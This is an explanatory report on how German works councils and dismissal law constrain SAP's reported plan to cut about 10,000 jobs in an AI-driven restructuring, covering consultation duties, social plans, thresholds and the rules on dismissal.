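# Labour negotiations and works-council limits on SAP's reported 10,000 job cuts

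## The reported cuts and the bodies that represent SAP's employees

SAP SE, based in Walldorf, Germany, makes software that large firms use to keep their books, order supplies and pay their staff. It employs more than 110,000 people worldwide. On 26 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs as it rebuilds its business around AI, and that the number could still change in talks with employee representatives. SAP had not confirmed the cuts by early December. If they go ahead, German law will shape those made in Germany, where employees elect bodies that have legal rights over large job cuts. These bodies are not unions and may not call strikes.

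### What Bloomberg and WirtschaftsWoche reported

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the cuts would amount to at least 9% of the workforce, according to Dina (2026) in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom*, published on the technology site The Next Web. SAP had asked every department to find places to cut, with the main focus on product and engineering and on sales. Both areas are also losing their leaders. Product chief Muhammad Alam's contract ends in March 2027, and sales chief Thomas Saueressig is leaving to run the cloud provider Ionos.

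The figure of 10,000 is a planning number from anonymous sources, who called it provisional. It counts posts, and the number of people who would lose their jobs could differ because SAP can close a post and move or retrain the person in it. CNA's *SAP reportedly considering at least 10,000 job cuts in AI restructuring* (2026) describes the plan as SAP's second major round of layoffs in about two years, but "layoffs" fits the first round only loosely, since the 2024 programme relied mostly on voluntary departures and retraining. SAP's shares fell in Frankfurt the morning after the news, according to Euronews' *SAP prüft laut Medien KI-Umbau mit mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (2026).

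A day after Bloomberg's report, the German business magazine WirtschaftsWoche published an account from its own insiders. Cornelißen (2026) summarised it in *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen*, for a German trade site on AI. One insider said that lists were already circulating and that the plans had become firmer some weeks earlier. Quotas reportedly differed by area, with some departments due to shrink by up to 20%, and SAP would announce the programme with its annual results in late January 2027.

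The January date has more support than the lists and quotas, which appear to rest on the insider alone. An employee representative confirmed the date to WirtschaftsWoche, and SAP announced its last big restructuring at the same time of year, with its annual results in January 2024. Cornelißen leaves open whether the lists contain posts or the names of people, which matters under German dismissal law.

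### What SAP itself has said

SAP told Bloomberg that it continuously reviews its organisation, but did not say whether it planned cuts. It told WirtschaftsWoche that AI was changing its business rapidly and that roles would evolve, but that it had not decided on further measures and would not comment on speculation. Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) reports that SAP also told the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, that it had not yet made a decision.

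In Inside IT's *SAP erwägt neuen massiven Stellenabbau* (2026), the journalist Hans Joerg Maron took these replies as stock phrases that companies use before job cuts, and so as a sign that something was planned. He may be right, but the wording is weak evidence because a company with no plan could answer in the same way. If SAP did have a plan, it would also have a legal reason to answer like this, since German employers must inform and consult the works council while a major change is still being planned. If SAP declared the matter settled in November, its employee representatives could argue that it had consulted them too late.

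SAP's executives have said more than its press office. Dominik Asam, the chief financial officer, told a Morgan Stanley conference in the week before the Bloomberg report that headcount had risen "a little bit" during 2026. He added that he "would be really surprised" if that trend did not reverse, as Dina reported. This remark is the closest to an on-the-record forecast of a smaller workforce, but it includes no number, date or explanation of how the decline would happen.

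Christian Klein, the chief executive, has talked more about a change in the kinds of work SAP needs. He expects AI to take over various software development tasks and to help sales staff prepare customer meetings and write up the results, though he expects SAP to keep employing salespeople. *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026) reports that on 3 December he declined to guarantee employees that their present jobs would survive. The German word used for "jobs" is *Tätigkeiten*, which refers more to the work people do than to their contracts. SAP could end a *Tätigkeit* and keep the employee, or end both, so Klein was neither announcing dismissals nor ruling them out.

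Netzwoche, drawing on the Süddeutsche Zeitung, wrote that total headcount could stay stable despite the cuts because Klein also wants to hire. He put the need for additional data scientists at 400 to 500, and SAP wants more people to introduce new products at customers' sites. Stable headcount is hard to reconcile with Asam's forecast. Five hundred data scientists would replace one in twenty of the reported 10,000 posts, and Netzwoche gives no figure for the customer-facing jobs needed to make up the rest. Headcount did stay roughly flat through the 2024 programme, however, so the idea is not far-fetched.

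In SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* (2026), dated 23 July, before the leak, Asam said the company was using AI internally to become both more effective and more efficient. In its half-year report, also published before the leak, SAP (2026) gave a related target for operating expenses, which it expects to grow in 2027 at 80% to 90% of the pace of revenue. It expects spending on sales and marketing, research and development, and administration each to fall slightly as a share of revenue, helped by its own AI tools. The first two are roughly the areas Bloomberg's sources named. But costs would still rise under that target, so nobody could have inferred 10,000 job cuts from it.

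In the same half-year report, SAP estimates restructuring costs for all of 2026 at between zero and €20 million, of which it had already booked €19 million by the end of June. The 2024 programme cost about €3 billion, so in July SAP was not expecting to book a large programme in 2026. This is equally consistent with an announcement in January 2027 and with SAP having had no plan in July.

### Where SAP's employees are

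On 30 June 2026 SAP had 112,019 employees in full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time workers as one. Cutting 10,000 posts would remove 8.9% of that total, consistent with the reported 9%. The workforce had grown by 3,090 in the previous twelve months. Other totals differ slightly, partly because some sources count people rather than full-time equivalents. SAP's *Social Performance* page listed 111,397 people, or 110,650 full-time equivalents, at the end of 2025. Inside IT put the number at around 113,000 in late November 2026.

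SAP divides its staff by function and by three regions: Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), the Americas, and Asia-Pacific with Japan (APJ). The two functions closest to the reported focus of the cuts look like this:

| Full-time equivalents, 30 June 2026 | EMEA | Americas | APJ | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 18,741 | 5,883 | 13,685 | 38,309 |
| Sales and marketing | 12,315 | 10,050 | 5,017 | 27,382 |
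| All functions | 51,345 | 28,195 | 32,479 | 112,019 |

The two functions together have 65,691 posts. If all 10,000 cuts fell there, they would eliminate about 15% of those posts, so a 20% quota for some departments is at least arithmetically plausible alongside a company-wide cut of 9%.

The regional table has no separate figure for Germany, but the whole of EMEA accounts for only 46% of SAP's workforce, so Dina's statement that most of SAP's staff work in Germany cannot be right. The rest work in the Americas and Asia-Pacific, where German works councils have no say over their jobs.

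The most important number for the negotiations is how many of the 10,000 jobs would be cut in Germany, but as Cornelißen noted, none of the reports includes it. The one precedent is from February 2009, when SAP planned to cut 3,300 jobs worldwide, 640 of them (19%) in Germany according to works council information. Both job figures come from Eurofound, the EU agency that records large restructurings. The same share of 10,000 would be about 1,900 jobs. This is an illustration and a poor forecast, because the company has changed a great deal since 2009 and nobody has suggested that SAP is working from that ratio.

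SAP may not have decided how to divide the cuts between countries. WirtschaftsWoche's insider said that the more employees in Germany left voluntarily, the fewer would have to go in the United States. If so, the German share would depend partly on how many people in Germany accept an offer, and therefore on its terms. A job-security agreement of October 2026 also affects what SAP can do in Germany, though the protection it gives is in dispute.

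### Works councils and works agreements

Bloomberg's sources spoke of talks with labour representatives. Inside IT described these as talks with the unions, which in Germany refers to the wrong people, though the paraphrase would be harmless in many other countries.

German employees have a say in their companies through codetermination (*Mitbestimmung*). They elect works councils in the workplace, and in large companies their representatives also hold some of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees top managers. Neither form of representation depends on union membership.

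Employees of an establishment elect a works council (*Betriebsrat*) to represent them in dealings with the employer. An establishment is roughly a site or an organisational unit with its own management. The Works Constitution Act gives employees the right to elect a council wherever an establishment regularly has at least five permanent employees of voting age. Regular elections take place every four years, most recently in spring 2026. The council represents everyone in the establishment except senior executives, whether or not they belong to a union, and the employer pays its costs. On some matters the employer only has to inform the council. On others it must consult the council, and on a third group it cannot act without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it.

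When the employer and works council agree, they usually write a works agreement (*Betriebsvereinbarung*), a contract that applies directly to the employees it covers, much as a statute would. Employees don't have to sign it, and they can give up rights under it only with the works council's consent. A collective agreement (*Tarifvertrag*) is between a union and either a single employer or an employers' association. As a rule, only union members are entitled to its terms, though many employers extend them to everybody.

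The law does not oblige employees to elect a works council, and SAP, founded in 1972, had none until 2006. DW's *SAP Mulls Moving Jobs To Eastern Europe* (2004) cites a June 2004 report in WirtschaftsWoche that SAP's then chief executive wanted to move hundreds of administrative posts from Walldorf to Eastern Europe. The local branch of the union IG Metall warned that up to 1,300 jobs in Germany could be at risk. An SAP spokesperson replied that no decision had been made. Events in November 2026 were similar, except that in 2004 the union could only warn, because Walldorf had no works council with a legal right to see the plan and negotiate over it.

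### Who would sit across the table

Several bodies now speak for SAP's employees, and they do different jobs.

| Body | Whom it represents | Its part in a programme of job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Local works council | Employees of one establishment | Negotiates over changes there; the employer must hear it before every dismissal |
| Group works council | Employees of SAP's German companies | Negotiates on matters that cross company lines and that the councils below it cannot settle |
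| SE works council | Employees in the European countries that its founding agreement covers | Receives information and gives its opinion on cross-border plans |
| Employee members of the supervisory board | Elected or appointed from the employee side; they owe their duty to the company | Question the executive board and vote on matters that need the board's approval |
| IG Metall and ver.di | Their own members | Advise works councils and members; may seek a collective agreement and strike for it |

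Many of SAP's German employees work for the parent company, SAP SE, and others work for SAP Deutschland, the sales and service company for the German market. A group works council (*Konzernbetriebsrat*) has authority only over matters that concern several companies in the group and that the individual companies' councils cannot settle among themselves. It cannot give orders to the local councils. A single programme for all of SAP's German companies, with common rules on who may leave and how much severance they receive, would very probably meet that test, but the closure of one team at one site would not. The design of SAP's plan will therefore help determine which council it has to deal with, and it may well have to deal with more than one.

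The SE works council is named after SAP's legal form, the *Societas Europaea* (SE), a type of company under EU law that SAP adopted in 2014. Press reports often call it SAP's European works council. It can ask questions and state a view on plans that affect more than one country, but it cannot veto them.

Employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair comes from the shareholders' side and has the casting vote in a tie.

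The two unions are separate from this structure, but their members serve in it. IG Metall began as a metalworkers' union and now also organises IT employees. Ver.di is the large service-sector union. Both have members at SAP, and union members can stand for the works councils on their own lists, alongside colleagues who belong to no union. A works council can therefore contain several camps, and a union's public criticism of an agreement may not reflect the view of the council that signed it. At SAP, IG Metall's Heidelberg branch attacked the October job-security agreement, which the employees' elected representatives had negotiated.

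### Why a works council cannot strike

Section 74 of the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between employer and works council. The council may not call a strike or organise a go-slow, and the employer may not lock employees out to put pressure on the council. The Act also obliges both sides to work together in good faith for the benefit of the employees and the establishment. If they reach a deadlock, the labour courts decide questions of law, and many other disputes can go to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A works council's leverage comes from procedure, because it can insist on information, take the time the law allows and, on some subjects, force a binding decision.

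Only unions can lawfully call strikes in Germany, because the courts allow strikes only in pursuit of something that a collective agreement could regulate, and only a union can conclude such an agreement for employees. A works council member who also belongs to a union may join a lawful strike like any other employee, but the council as a body may not take part.

No collective wage agreement covers SAP's employees in Germany. The company determines pay through individual contracts and its own salary system, so no union contract there limits dismissals or sets severance pay, as some do in German manufacturing. Any protection beyond what the law provides comes from employees' own contracts and from works agreements.

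While a collective agreement is in force, the union that signed it may not strike over the matters it regulates. SAP has no such agreement, so IG Metall or ver.di could lawfully strike for one on severance pay and retraining for employees who lose their jobs. The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, accepted strikes for this purpose in 2007, even though works councils have their own right to negotiate compensation for the same cuts. But a strike requires enough members who are willing to walk out, and they are not easy to find at a software company that has never had a collective wage agreement.

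## What a German works council can block, delay or make SAP pay for

A works council may not call a strike, so it has to rely on its rights under the Works Constitution Act. For large job cuts, the main ones are in section 106, on information about the company's finances, and sections 111 to 113, on major changes to an establishment. SAP's councils can use these rights to see the company's plans, negotiate over them and obtain money for employees who lose their jobs, but not to forbid the cuts. If the talks fail, an outside panel can order SAP to compensate employees but not to keep the posts.

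### What SAP must disclose, and when

Any company with more than 100 permanent employees must have a finance committee (*Wirtschaftsausschuss*) of three to seven employees, at least one of them a works council member. Under section 106, the employer must inform this committee fully and in good time about the company's finances, including rationalisation plans, new working methods, the closure or shrinking of establishments, and the effects on staffing. The employer may withhold information that would put trade or business secrets at risk. If the committee thinks it was told too little or too late, and the employer and works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

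A plan to rebuild SAP around AI would fall under several of these headings, so the finance committee should be among the first employee bodies to hear about it. Under section 92, the employer must also tell the works council itself about future staffing needs and the resulting measures.

Section 111 applies once a plan amounts to an operational change (*Betriebsänderung*). The Act lists five kinds:

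- cutting back or closing an establishment or an important part of it;
- moving it;
- merging it with another or splitting it;
- fundamentally changing its organisation, purpose or equipment;
- introducing fundamentally new working methods.

The Federal Labour Court treats a large enough staff reduction as a cutback in operations, even if every building and machine stays in place. The employer must therefore inform the works council of the planned reduction and consult it. In companies with more than 300 employees, the council may bring in a consultant at the employer's expense.

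Consultation obliges SAP to discuss alternatives but not to adopt them. Under section 92a the council can propose shorter hours, retraining or reorganising the work, and SAP would have to give written reasons for rejecting a proposal. A motion before the Bundestag, the German parliament, criticises this as too weak. It cites works councils that drew up detailed plans for a cheaper production line and better use of their plant, but management was legally free to ignore those plans.

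### Do the circulating lists mean that SAP is already late?

SAP may already have had to inform its works councils about the plans behind the reported lists, even if, as it said, it had not decided on further measures. The duty covers *planned* changes, because a council that hears of a change only after the decision can no longer influence it. The duty begins when the employer moves from preliminary thinking to concrete planning, according to Boemke's *Mitbestimmungsrecht I*, a set of law lecture slides from Leipzig University.

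Much therefore depends on what the lists contain. If managers were only answering a head-office request to look for savings, SAP could fairly say it was still collecting options. A list that gives each department at a German site a quota looks much more like concrete planning, especially if SAP has already chosen an announcement date. A list of names would mean SAP had begun choosing between employees, and section 95 requires the works council's consent to any general guidelines for that choice.

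But the lists would not prove a breach, because SAP may have informed the councils in confidence. Section 79 forbids council members to reveal business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, so their silence is not evidence that they knew nothing. SAP may also have had worldwide quotas but no German figures yet, in which case there was no definite change to a German establishment to discuss. On the reported facts, the duty had probably arisen if the quotas covered German departments. Nobody has reported whether SAP fulfilled it.

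The maximum fine for informing the works council late is €10,000. SAP would risk more by starting the cuts before it had finished negotiating.

### Negotiating over whether and how to cut

The next step is the reconciliation of interests (*Interessenausgleich*), which covers both the negotiation on whether, when and how the employer makes the change and any resulting agreement. According to Kluge Seminare (2024), a training provider, such an agreement can cap the number of posts cut, fix dates, provide for transfers and specify whether staff leave voluntarily or are dismissed. The talks could therefore change the number of job cuts, as Bloomberg's sources said, but only if SAP agrees.

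If the two sides cannot agree, either may ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate. If neither does, or mediation fails, either may go to a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). The labour court appoints the board's neutral chair if they cannot agree on one, and the employer pays for the board. The board can only try to bring the sides together on a reconciliation of interests. For example, it could suggest that SAP cut 600 posts at a site instead of 900, but SAP could refuse.

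The council can delay the cuts through the negotiation procedure. If talks produce no agreement, the Federal Labour Court expects the employer to go as far as the conciliation board before it starts the cuts, so SAP could not abandon the talks after two unproductive meetings. The Act sets no time limit. From 1996 to 1998, an employer had done enough after two months of talks, or one month after either side called in the board, but Parliament then removed that limit.

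The employers' federation BDA complains in *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb*, a September 2026 news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, that works councils can delay these talks considerably and so block urgent restructurings. It wants a deadline back, after which employers could decide alone. The BDA is lobbying and has reason to describe the delays as severe, but it would hardly campaign for a deadline if the present rules didn't burden its members.

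What a council can gain from a delay depends on how much of a hurry the employer is in. *Interessenausgleich und Sozialplan* (Laßmann and Riegel, 2017), a study for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, draws on 148 agreements about operational changes, most of them from 2008 to 2015. In the experience of Laßmann and Riegel, who both advise works councils, a council facing an employer in a hurry has little chance of reshaping the change but a good chance of winning high compensation. With more time, the two sides can work out gentler solutions, such as a hiring freeze while people leave voluntarily, but the employer is then less willing to pay for cooperation.

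Long negotiations in Germany could make it harder for SAP to meet its cost target for 2027. SAP wants operating expenses to grow more slowly than revenue that year, and every month of talks would push savings from German job cuts further towards 2028. It could offset some of that delay by cutting jobs faster in other countries. The reported announcement in January 2027 would not by itself put SAP under time pressure, because it could announce a target for Germany then and negotiate for months afterwards.

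Laßmann and Riegel also note that few agreements describe the operational change precisely, so employees often have no clear standard by which to show that the employer has broken its word. Under the prevailing legal view, which some lawyers dispute, the works council cannot sue to enforce a reconciliation of interests. Individual employees can claim money if a breach harms them. A cap on job cuts would therefore be safer in a works agreement that employees can enforce directly than in a loosely worded reconciliation of interests.

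### Making SAP pay through a social plan

A social plan (*Sozialplan*) compensates employees for financial losses from the change, usually with severance pay and sometimes with money for moving expenses or longer commutes. Here, if the two sides have not agreed, the conciliation board can impose a plan by vote. The chair does not take part in the first vote. If it is tied, the board discusses the matter further and votes again, this time with the chair. The board's ruling binds SAP as a works agreement would.

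The Act contains no formula for severance. The board has to consider each person's losses and prospects on the labour market, and it must exclude anyone who turns down a reasonable job elsewhere in the group. It may not place an unreasonable financial burden on the company or endanger the remaining jobs. These last two limits matter most at a firm close to insolvency, and they leave the board wide discretion at a profitable company like SAP.

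In a hypothetical case where 1,000 employees earning €7,000 a month leave, each extra month's pay in the severance formula would cost SAP €7 million, and ten extra months would cost €70 million. That is enough to bargain over, but it is small compared with the roughly €3 billion SAP spent on its 2024 programme. Higher severance might persuade SAP to drop cuts that save little, but it would probably not stop cuts that SAP considered central to its strategy.

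Works councils get more from the social plan by negotiating it together with the reconciliation of interests. In 71 of the 148 agreements that Laßmann and Riegel examined, the employer and the council combined the two in a single document. Negotiating them together lets the council accept less severance than it could force in return for fewer dismissals, which it has no power to require. Employers often ask to finish the reconciliation of interests first so that they can begin the cuts. A council that agrees gives up its strongest leverage, because the employer no longer needs anything from it.

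SAP may face demands for compensation from a union as well as the works council. Employers often face a union campaign for a collective agreement on compensation while they negotiate the social plan with the works council. Zeppenfeld (2024) calls this a concerted double strategy in *Tarifsozialplan*.

### Going ahead without trying to agree

Section 113 entitles employees to compensation (*Nachteilsausgleich*) if the employer departs from an agreed reconciliation of interests without a compelling reason, or carries out an operational change without having properly tried to reach such an agreement. Employees who lose their jobs as a result can sue for up to 12 months' pay, or up to 18 months' for some older employees with long service. Those who keep their jobs but suffer other financial losses can recover them for up to a year.

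Skipping the talks does not invalidate the dismissals. If SAP dismissed the 1,000 employees in the example above without trying to reach an agreement, it could owe them up to €84 million, or 12 months' pay each, but they would still be out of work unless they could challenge their dismissals on other grounds. The Federal Labour Court also allows employers to offset this compensation against severance from a social plan, so where severance is already high, skipping the talks may add almost nothing to what the employer owes.

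### Can a court halt the cuts during the talks?

Because the penalty is only money, works councils sometimes ask a labour court for an interim injunction that forbids dismissals until the negotiations end. Regional labour courts disagree on whether the Act allows this. Those in Hamm, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein have granted such injunctions, while those in Düsseldorf, Cologne and Nuremberg have refused them.

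Courts that refuse injunctions argue that Parliament chose the remedy in section 113, and that an injunction would give the council a temporary veto over a decision the Act leaves to the employer. Courts that grant them reply that a right to negotiate is worthless if the employer can finish the cuts first. They also rely on an EU directive that requires effective remedies when employers fail to inform and consult their staff. The argument for injunctions seems closer to the purpose of section 111, but the argument against them fits the wording of section 113 better. The Federal Labour Court cannot resolve the split in these cases because interim proceedings end at the regional courts.

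If a company-wide or group-wide council negotiates the programme, it must seek any injunction against dismissals from the labour court responsible for SAP's registered seat in Walldorf, Baden-Württemberg. The state's regional labour court has refused such injunctions, though a different chamber could decide otherwise. Even a successful application would stop the dismissals only until the talks ended. The court could threaten a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach, so the total could be large if every notice of dismissal counted as a breach.

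### The thresholds at a site with 10,000 employees

These rights apply only when a staff reduction reaches a certain size. In establishments with more than 600 employees, case law sets the threshold for an operational change at 5% of the workforce, according to *Interessenausgleich und Sozialplan*, a guide by the law firm CMS. If the change consists only of staff cuts, the council can force a social plan only if the cuts reach a second threshold, set by section 112a. In establishments with 500 or more employees, that threshold is 10% of the workforce, and at least 60 people. In an establishment of 10,000, the two thresholds are 500 and 1,000 people.

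| Job losses that count | Must SAP negotiate a reconciliation of interests? | Can the council force a social plan on staff cuts alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | No | No |
| 500 to 999 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 or more | Yes | Yes |

Krause's teaching notes for law students, *Kollektives Arbeitsrecht III* (2012), set out both thresholds. If job cuts fall between the two, the employer must inform, consult and negotiate, and employees can claim compensation if it does not, but a social plan is voluntary. If SAP applied the reported worldwide cut of 9% evenly, this site would lose 900 posts and fall between the thresholds. The courts apply the percentages to each establishment separately, so a department that loses 20% of its staff does not by itself put a large site over either threshold.

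The 10% rule covers only changes that consist solely of staff cuts. If SAP removed 900 posts and also fundamentally reorganised how the site works, the council could force a social plan even if the cuts fell below the 10% threshold.

Under section 112a, the total includes both dismissed employees and those who leave under a termination agreement that the employer brought about because of the operational change. The courts also count both groups toward the 5% threshold. If SAP dismissed 300 people at the site and persuaded another 750 to sign termination agreements, the total would be 1,050 and the council could force a social plan. It could also do so if all 1,050 left under such agreements.

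People who leave for a better job or retire at the normal age do not count, but those who leave under a voluntary departure programme can be harder to classify. The Federal Labour Court asks whether the employer led the person to leave to avoid a dismissal that a specific planned change would otherwise have required. A general remark that the future looks uncertain is not enough. An offer to a team whose work SAP is about to end would easily pass that test. If SAP made the offer to all its employees in Germany, it could argue that many who accepted had never been at risk of dismissal.

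### Could SAP cut 1–2% a year instead?

At the same site, cutting 1–2% of posts a year would mean 100 to 200 cuts annually. The total would reach 5%, or 500 posts, after two and a half to five years, but no single year would come near that number.

CMS warns that employers cannot simply avoid the thresholds by cutting jobs in stages, which German lawyers call salami tactics. The Federal Labour Court considers whether the stages come from a single plan, as it did in a 2006 decision that Krause summarises. If they do, the court counts the cuts together, even when they are far apart in time. If the employer makes a new decision each year in response to new circumstances, the court counts each cut separately. Stages that are close together suggest a single plan, but the employer can show otherwise.

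For SAP, the answer would depend largely on its own documents. If it announced a programme in January 2027 with a target for Germany and then spread the cuts over four years, the announcement would be evidence against it. SAP would be in a much stronger position if it set staffing in each annual budget and left some vacancies unfilled. That approach would probably be lawful, but it is slow and hard to reconcile with the reported plan to remove at least 10,000 posts worldwide in one reorganisation.

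### Which council negotiates a programme for all of Germany

Under the Act, the local works council is responsible by default. If a company has several establishments, their councils must form a central works council (*Gesamtbetriebsrat*), which deals with matters that affect more than one establishment and that the local councils cannot settle on their own. The same test applies one level up, to the group works council. The employer cannot meet this test merely by showing that a single negotiating partner would be more convenient.

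The group works council would normally negotiate a plan that moves work and people between SAP SE and SAP Deutschland under one overall quota, because no council below it could negotiate one part without affecting the others. If the reorganisation covered departments at several sites but only within SAP SE, SAP SE's central works council would negotiate. A council can also vote to refer a matter to the council above it and keep the final decision.

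The reconciliation of interests and the social plan need not be negotiated at the same level. The Federal Labour Court examines responsibility for each separately, so a group works council could negotiate which functions SAP cuts while local or central councils negotiated severance. However, a common severance budget for the whole programme would make a common social plan more likely. SAP has reason to clarify early which councils are responsible. If it negotiated with the wrong one, a court might find that it had never properly tried to reach agreement, and employees could then claim compensation under section 113.

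### When AI is itself the operational change

The way SAP uses AI could also trigger section 111, even before the company has settled on a number of job cuts. The official translation has "entirely new work methods", but the German word for "entirely" is *grundlegend*, which means "fundamentally" and is less strict. A method is compared with how people in that establishment worked before, so it can be fundamentally new there even if competitors already use it.

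A coding assistant that suggests the next line would probably not meet this test, since developers would still do much the same work. If AI agents wrote most of the code and developers switched to setting tasks and checking results, the council would have a good case. Cornelißen, citing Bloomberg, writes that Klein wants to change fundamentally how SAP develops and sells software, and the German word there is also *grundlegend*. This is a journalist's paraphrase of unnamed sources, so it isn't evidence of what SAP will do at a particular site. But if SAP describes its programme in similar terms in January, it will struggle to argue that it is only reducing staff.

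If the council succeeds with this argument, the job cuts do not have to reach the 5% or 10% thresholds. The council can demand negotiations over the new working methods and force a social plan for the losses they cause. Its main difficulty may be showing when those methods became fundamentally new. SAP was already using AI internally in the summer of 2026, and the moment of change is hard to identify when tools spread gradually from team to team.

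### Experts, monitoring and retraining

Section 90 requires the employer to inform the works council of plans to use AI in working procedures and to discuss the effects on employees. The council may also call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 section 80 has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the cost.

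This could affect how many jobs SAP cuts. If SAP argued that a tool would save a department a fifth of its working time, an expert could examine how SAP had measured the saving and whether it had deducted the time spent checking the tool's output. If the calculation was weak, the council would have a factual argument for a smaller cut, though SAP could still go ahead.

The council can temporarily block AI software only on monitoring grounds. Under section 87, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical systems "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to cover any system *capable* of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule would cover a coding tool that records each developer's prompts and accepted suggestions, or an AI sales assistant that logs each person's customer meetings.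 If SAP introduced either without agreement, the council could obtain an injunction, and the courts agree on that principle.

The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser, because the employer had no access to the data from those accounts and so could not use it for monitoring. When the right applies and the sides disagree, the conciliation board decides. It can restrict what the software records and who may see the records, but it cannot make SAP promise to keep jobs in return for using the software.

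A council's bargaining power therefore comes from timing. SAP wants its staff to work with new AI tools soon, and a council could offer quick agreement on them in return for concessions on job cuts. SAP would have less reason to accept if its councils had already approved the tools under a general agreement. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, recommends that such an agreement include rules on introducing and changing AI systems, training, monitoring and settling disputes.

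Retraining bears more directly on employment. Under section 97, if an employer's measures change people's work so much that their skills no longer suffice, the council has a say in the training that follows, and the conciliation board can impose a result. SAP might have to train developers for new duties before it could plausibly claim they were unable to do them. The section does not create a post for someone whose work disappears altogether.

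In the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), the governing coalition promised in July to make new workplace software and updates easier to introduce while respecting works councils' rights. It asked employers and unions to propose by mid-October how to do this. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) expected any change only in the medium term. By December, employers and unions had agreed a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), so talks at SAP in early 2027 would probably take place under the existing rules.

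## When SAP may dismiss employees in Germany, singly and in large numbers

A works council cannot forbid SAP to cut jobs, but every employee SAP dismisses can ask a labour court to review the dismissal. The court would apply the Protection against Dismissal Act (*Kündigungsschutzgesetz*), which covers employees with more than six months' service in all but very small firms. If SAP dismissed 30 or more people at a large site within 30 days, it would also have to follow EU rules on collective redundancies. These rules are procedural, but a mistake in following them can make a dismissal void even if the employer had good reasons for it.

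### The conditions for a dismissal for business reasons

Section 1 of the Act allows a dismissal for business reasons (*betriebsbedingte Kündigung*) when "urgent operational requirements" rule out keeping the employee on. The employer must have made a business decision that removes the work, have no suitable vacancy, and have chosen among comparable employees on social grounds.

The courts barely review the business decision itself. A judge may ask whether SAP really made it and whether it was plainly irrational or arbitrary, but not whether it was wise or whether such a profitable company needed to save money. A German court would normally accept a decision to stop developing a product, remove a layer of management or move a support team's work to India. But SAP would have to prove that the decision leaves too little work for the people it dismisses.

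The court asks whether the employer could reliably expect, on the day the employee received the dismissal letter, that the work would be gone by the end of the notice period. SAP would therefore not have to wait until an AI tool was running, but it would need firm plans for introducing it. If the forecast proves wrong before the notice period ends, the employee can usually demand the job back.

On 3 December, Klein declined to rule out that employees' present work could end, but that would meet only the first condition for dismissal. SAP would still have to look for another post for each affected employee and compare that person with colleagues.

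### Is "AI makes us more productive" enough?

A decision to cut jobs probably isn't enough on its own to justify dismissals. The Federal Labour Court has held since 1999 that an employer must explain more when its business decision is little more than a decision to employ fewer people. If SAP closed a product line, the link to the lost jobs would be obvious. If it simply decided that a department should manage with 20% fewer people, it would have to show which tasks would disappear or shrink, and how the remaining employees could do the rest within their normal hours.

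If an AI coding tool raises the hourly output of a hypothetical team of 50 developers by 20%, the same work takes 83% of the old hours, or about 42 developers. The gain therefore covers eight posts, not the ten that SAP might infer from the 20% figure. The reduction is smaller if the developers also spend an hour or two a week checking the tool's code and the 20% figure leaves that time out. If SAP uses the freed hours to build more features, there may be no surplus of labour at all.

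SAP may decide how much software it produces, so it could lawfully hold output steady and use the entire productivity gain to cut staff. It would then have to state that decision and keep to it. A court would want figures for the team concerned, such as the hours each task took before and after the team began using the tool. A vendor's study or a company-wide average would be weak evidence, because productivity gains vary by task.

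SAP could base dismissals in the same department on a closed product or on work moved abroad instead of on AI, and would not then have to prove that any tool saves time. Its public statements about AI would not bind it to citing AI in court, but they could cause trouble if SAP told investors that AI had replaced the work and told a judge that the work had moved to Bangalore.

### When SAP is hiring for AI posts at the same time

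An employer may not dismiss someone for business reasons if it has another suitable post for that person. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this rule even when the works council has not objected, although the text in Haufe's *Kündigungsschutzgesetz § 1 Sozial ungerechtfertigte Kündigungen* seems to require a written objection. The rule covers posts that are free when the employee receives the dismissal letter or that the employer can expect to become free by the end of the notice period.

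Klein's estimate that SAP needs 400 to 500 more data scientists therefore matters for dismissals, at least for the posts in Germany. SAP would have to offer a post to an employee who is qualified for it or could be after reasonable retraining. If the only suitable post is on worse terms, SAP would have to offer it before ending the employment, but it would not have to offer a promotion.

SAP has considerable freedom because the employer decides what qualifications a post requires. If it asks for several years' experience in machine learning, many developers and most salespeople will fall short, and no court would expect SAP to put them through a degree course. But the requirements must be objectively connected to the work. If SAP renamed a developer's post "AI engineer", left the duties much the same and advertised it externally, the developer would have a strong argument that the work still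 existed. German law does not allow an employer to dismiss one person for business reasons merely to hire another for the same work.

The rule normally covers vacancies only in the company that employs the person, so an SAP Deutschland consultant could not usually claim a post at SAP SE unless the employment contract or a promise by the employer provides for transfers within the group. The Federal Labour Court has also held that employers generally do not have to offer vacancies in establishments abroad. If SAP dismissed developers in Walldorf while hiring data scientists in India, the Indian vacancies would seldom help those developers in court.

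### Choosing between colleagues

If SAP cuts fewer jobs than there are employees doing comparable work, it must choose whom to dismiss by social selection (*Sozialauswahl*). Under the Act, it must consider each employee's length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability, but it has some discretion in weighing them.

Many employers use points to decide whom to dismiss first. A scheme might give one point for each year of age, one for each of the first ten years of service and two for each later year, four for each child and eight for a spouse. A married developer of 52 with 22 years' service and two children would then have 102 points. A single, childless developer of 31 with four years' service would have 35 and would have to be dismissed first.

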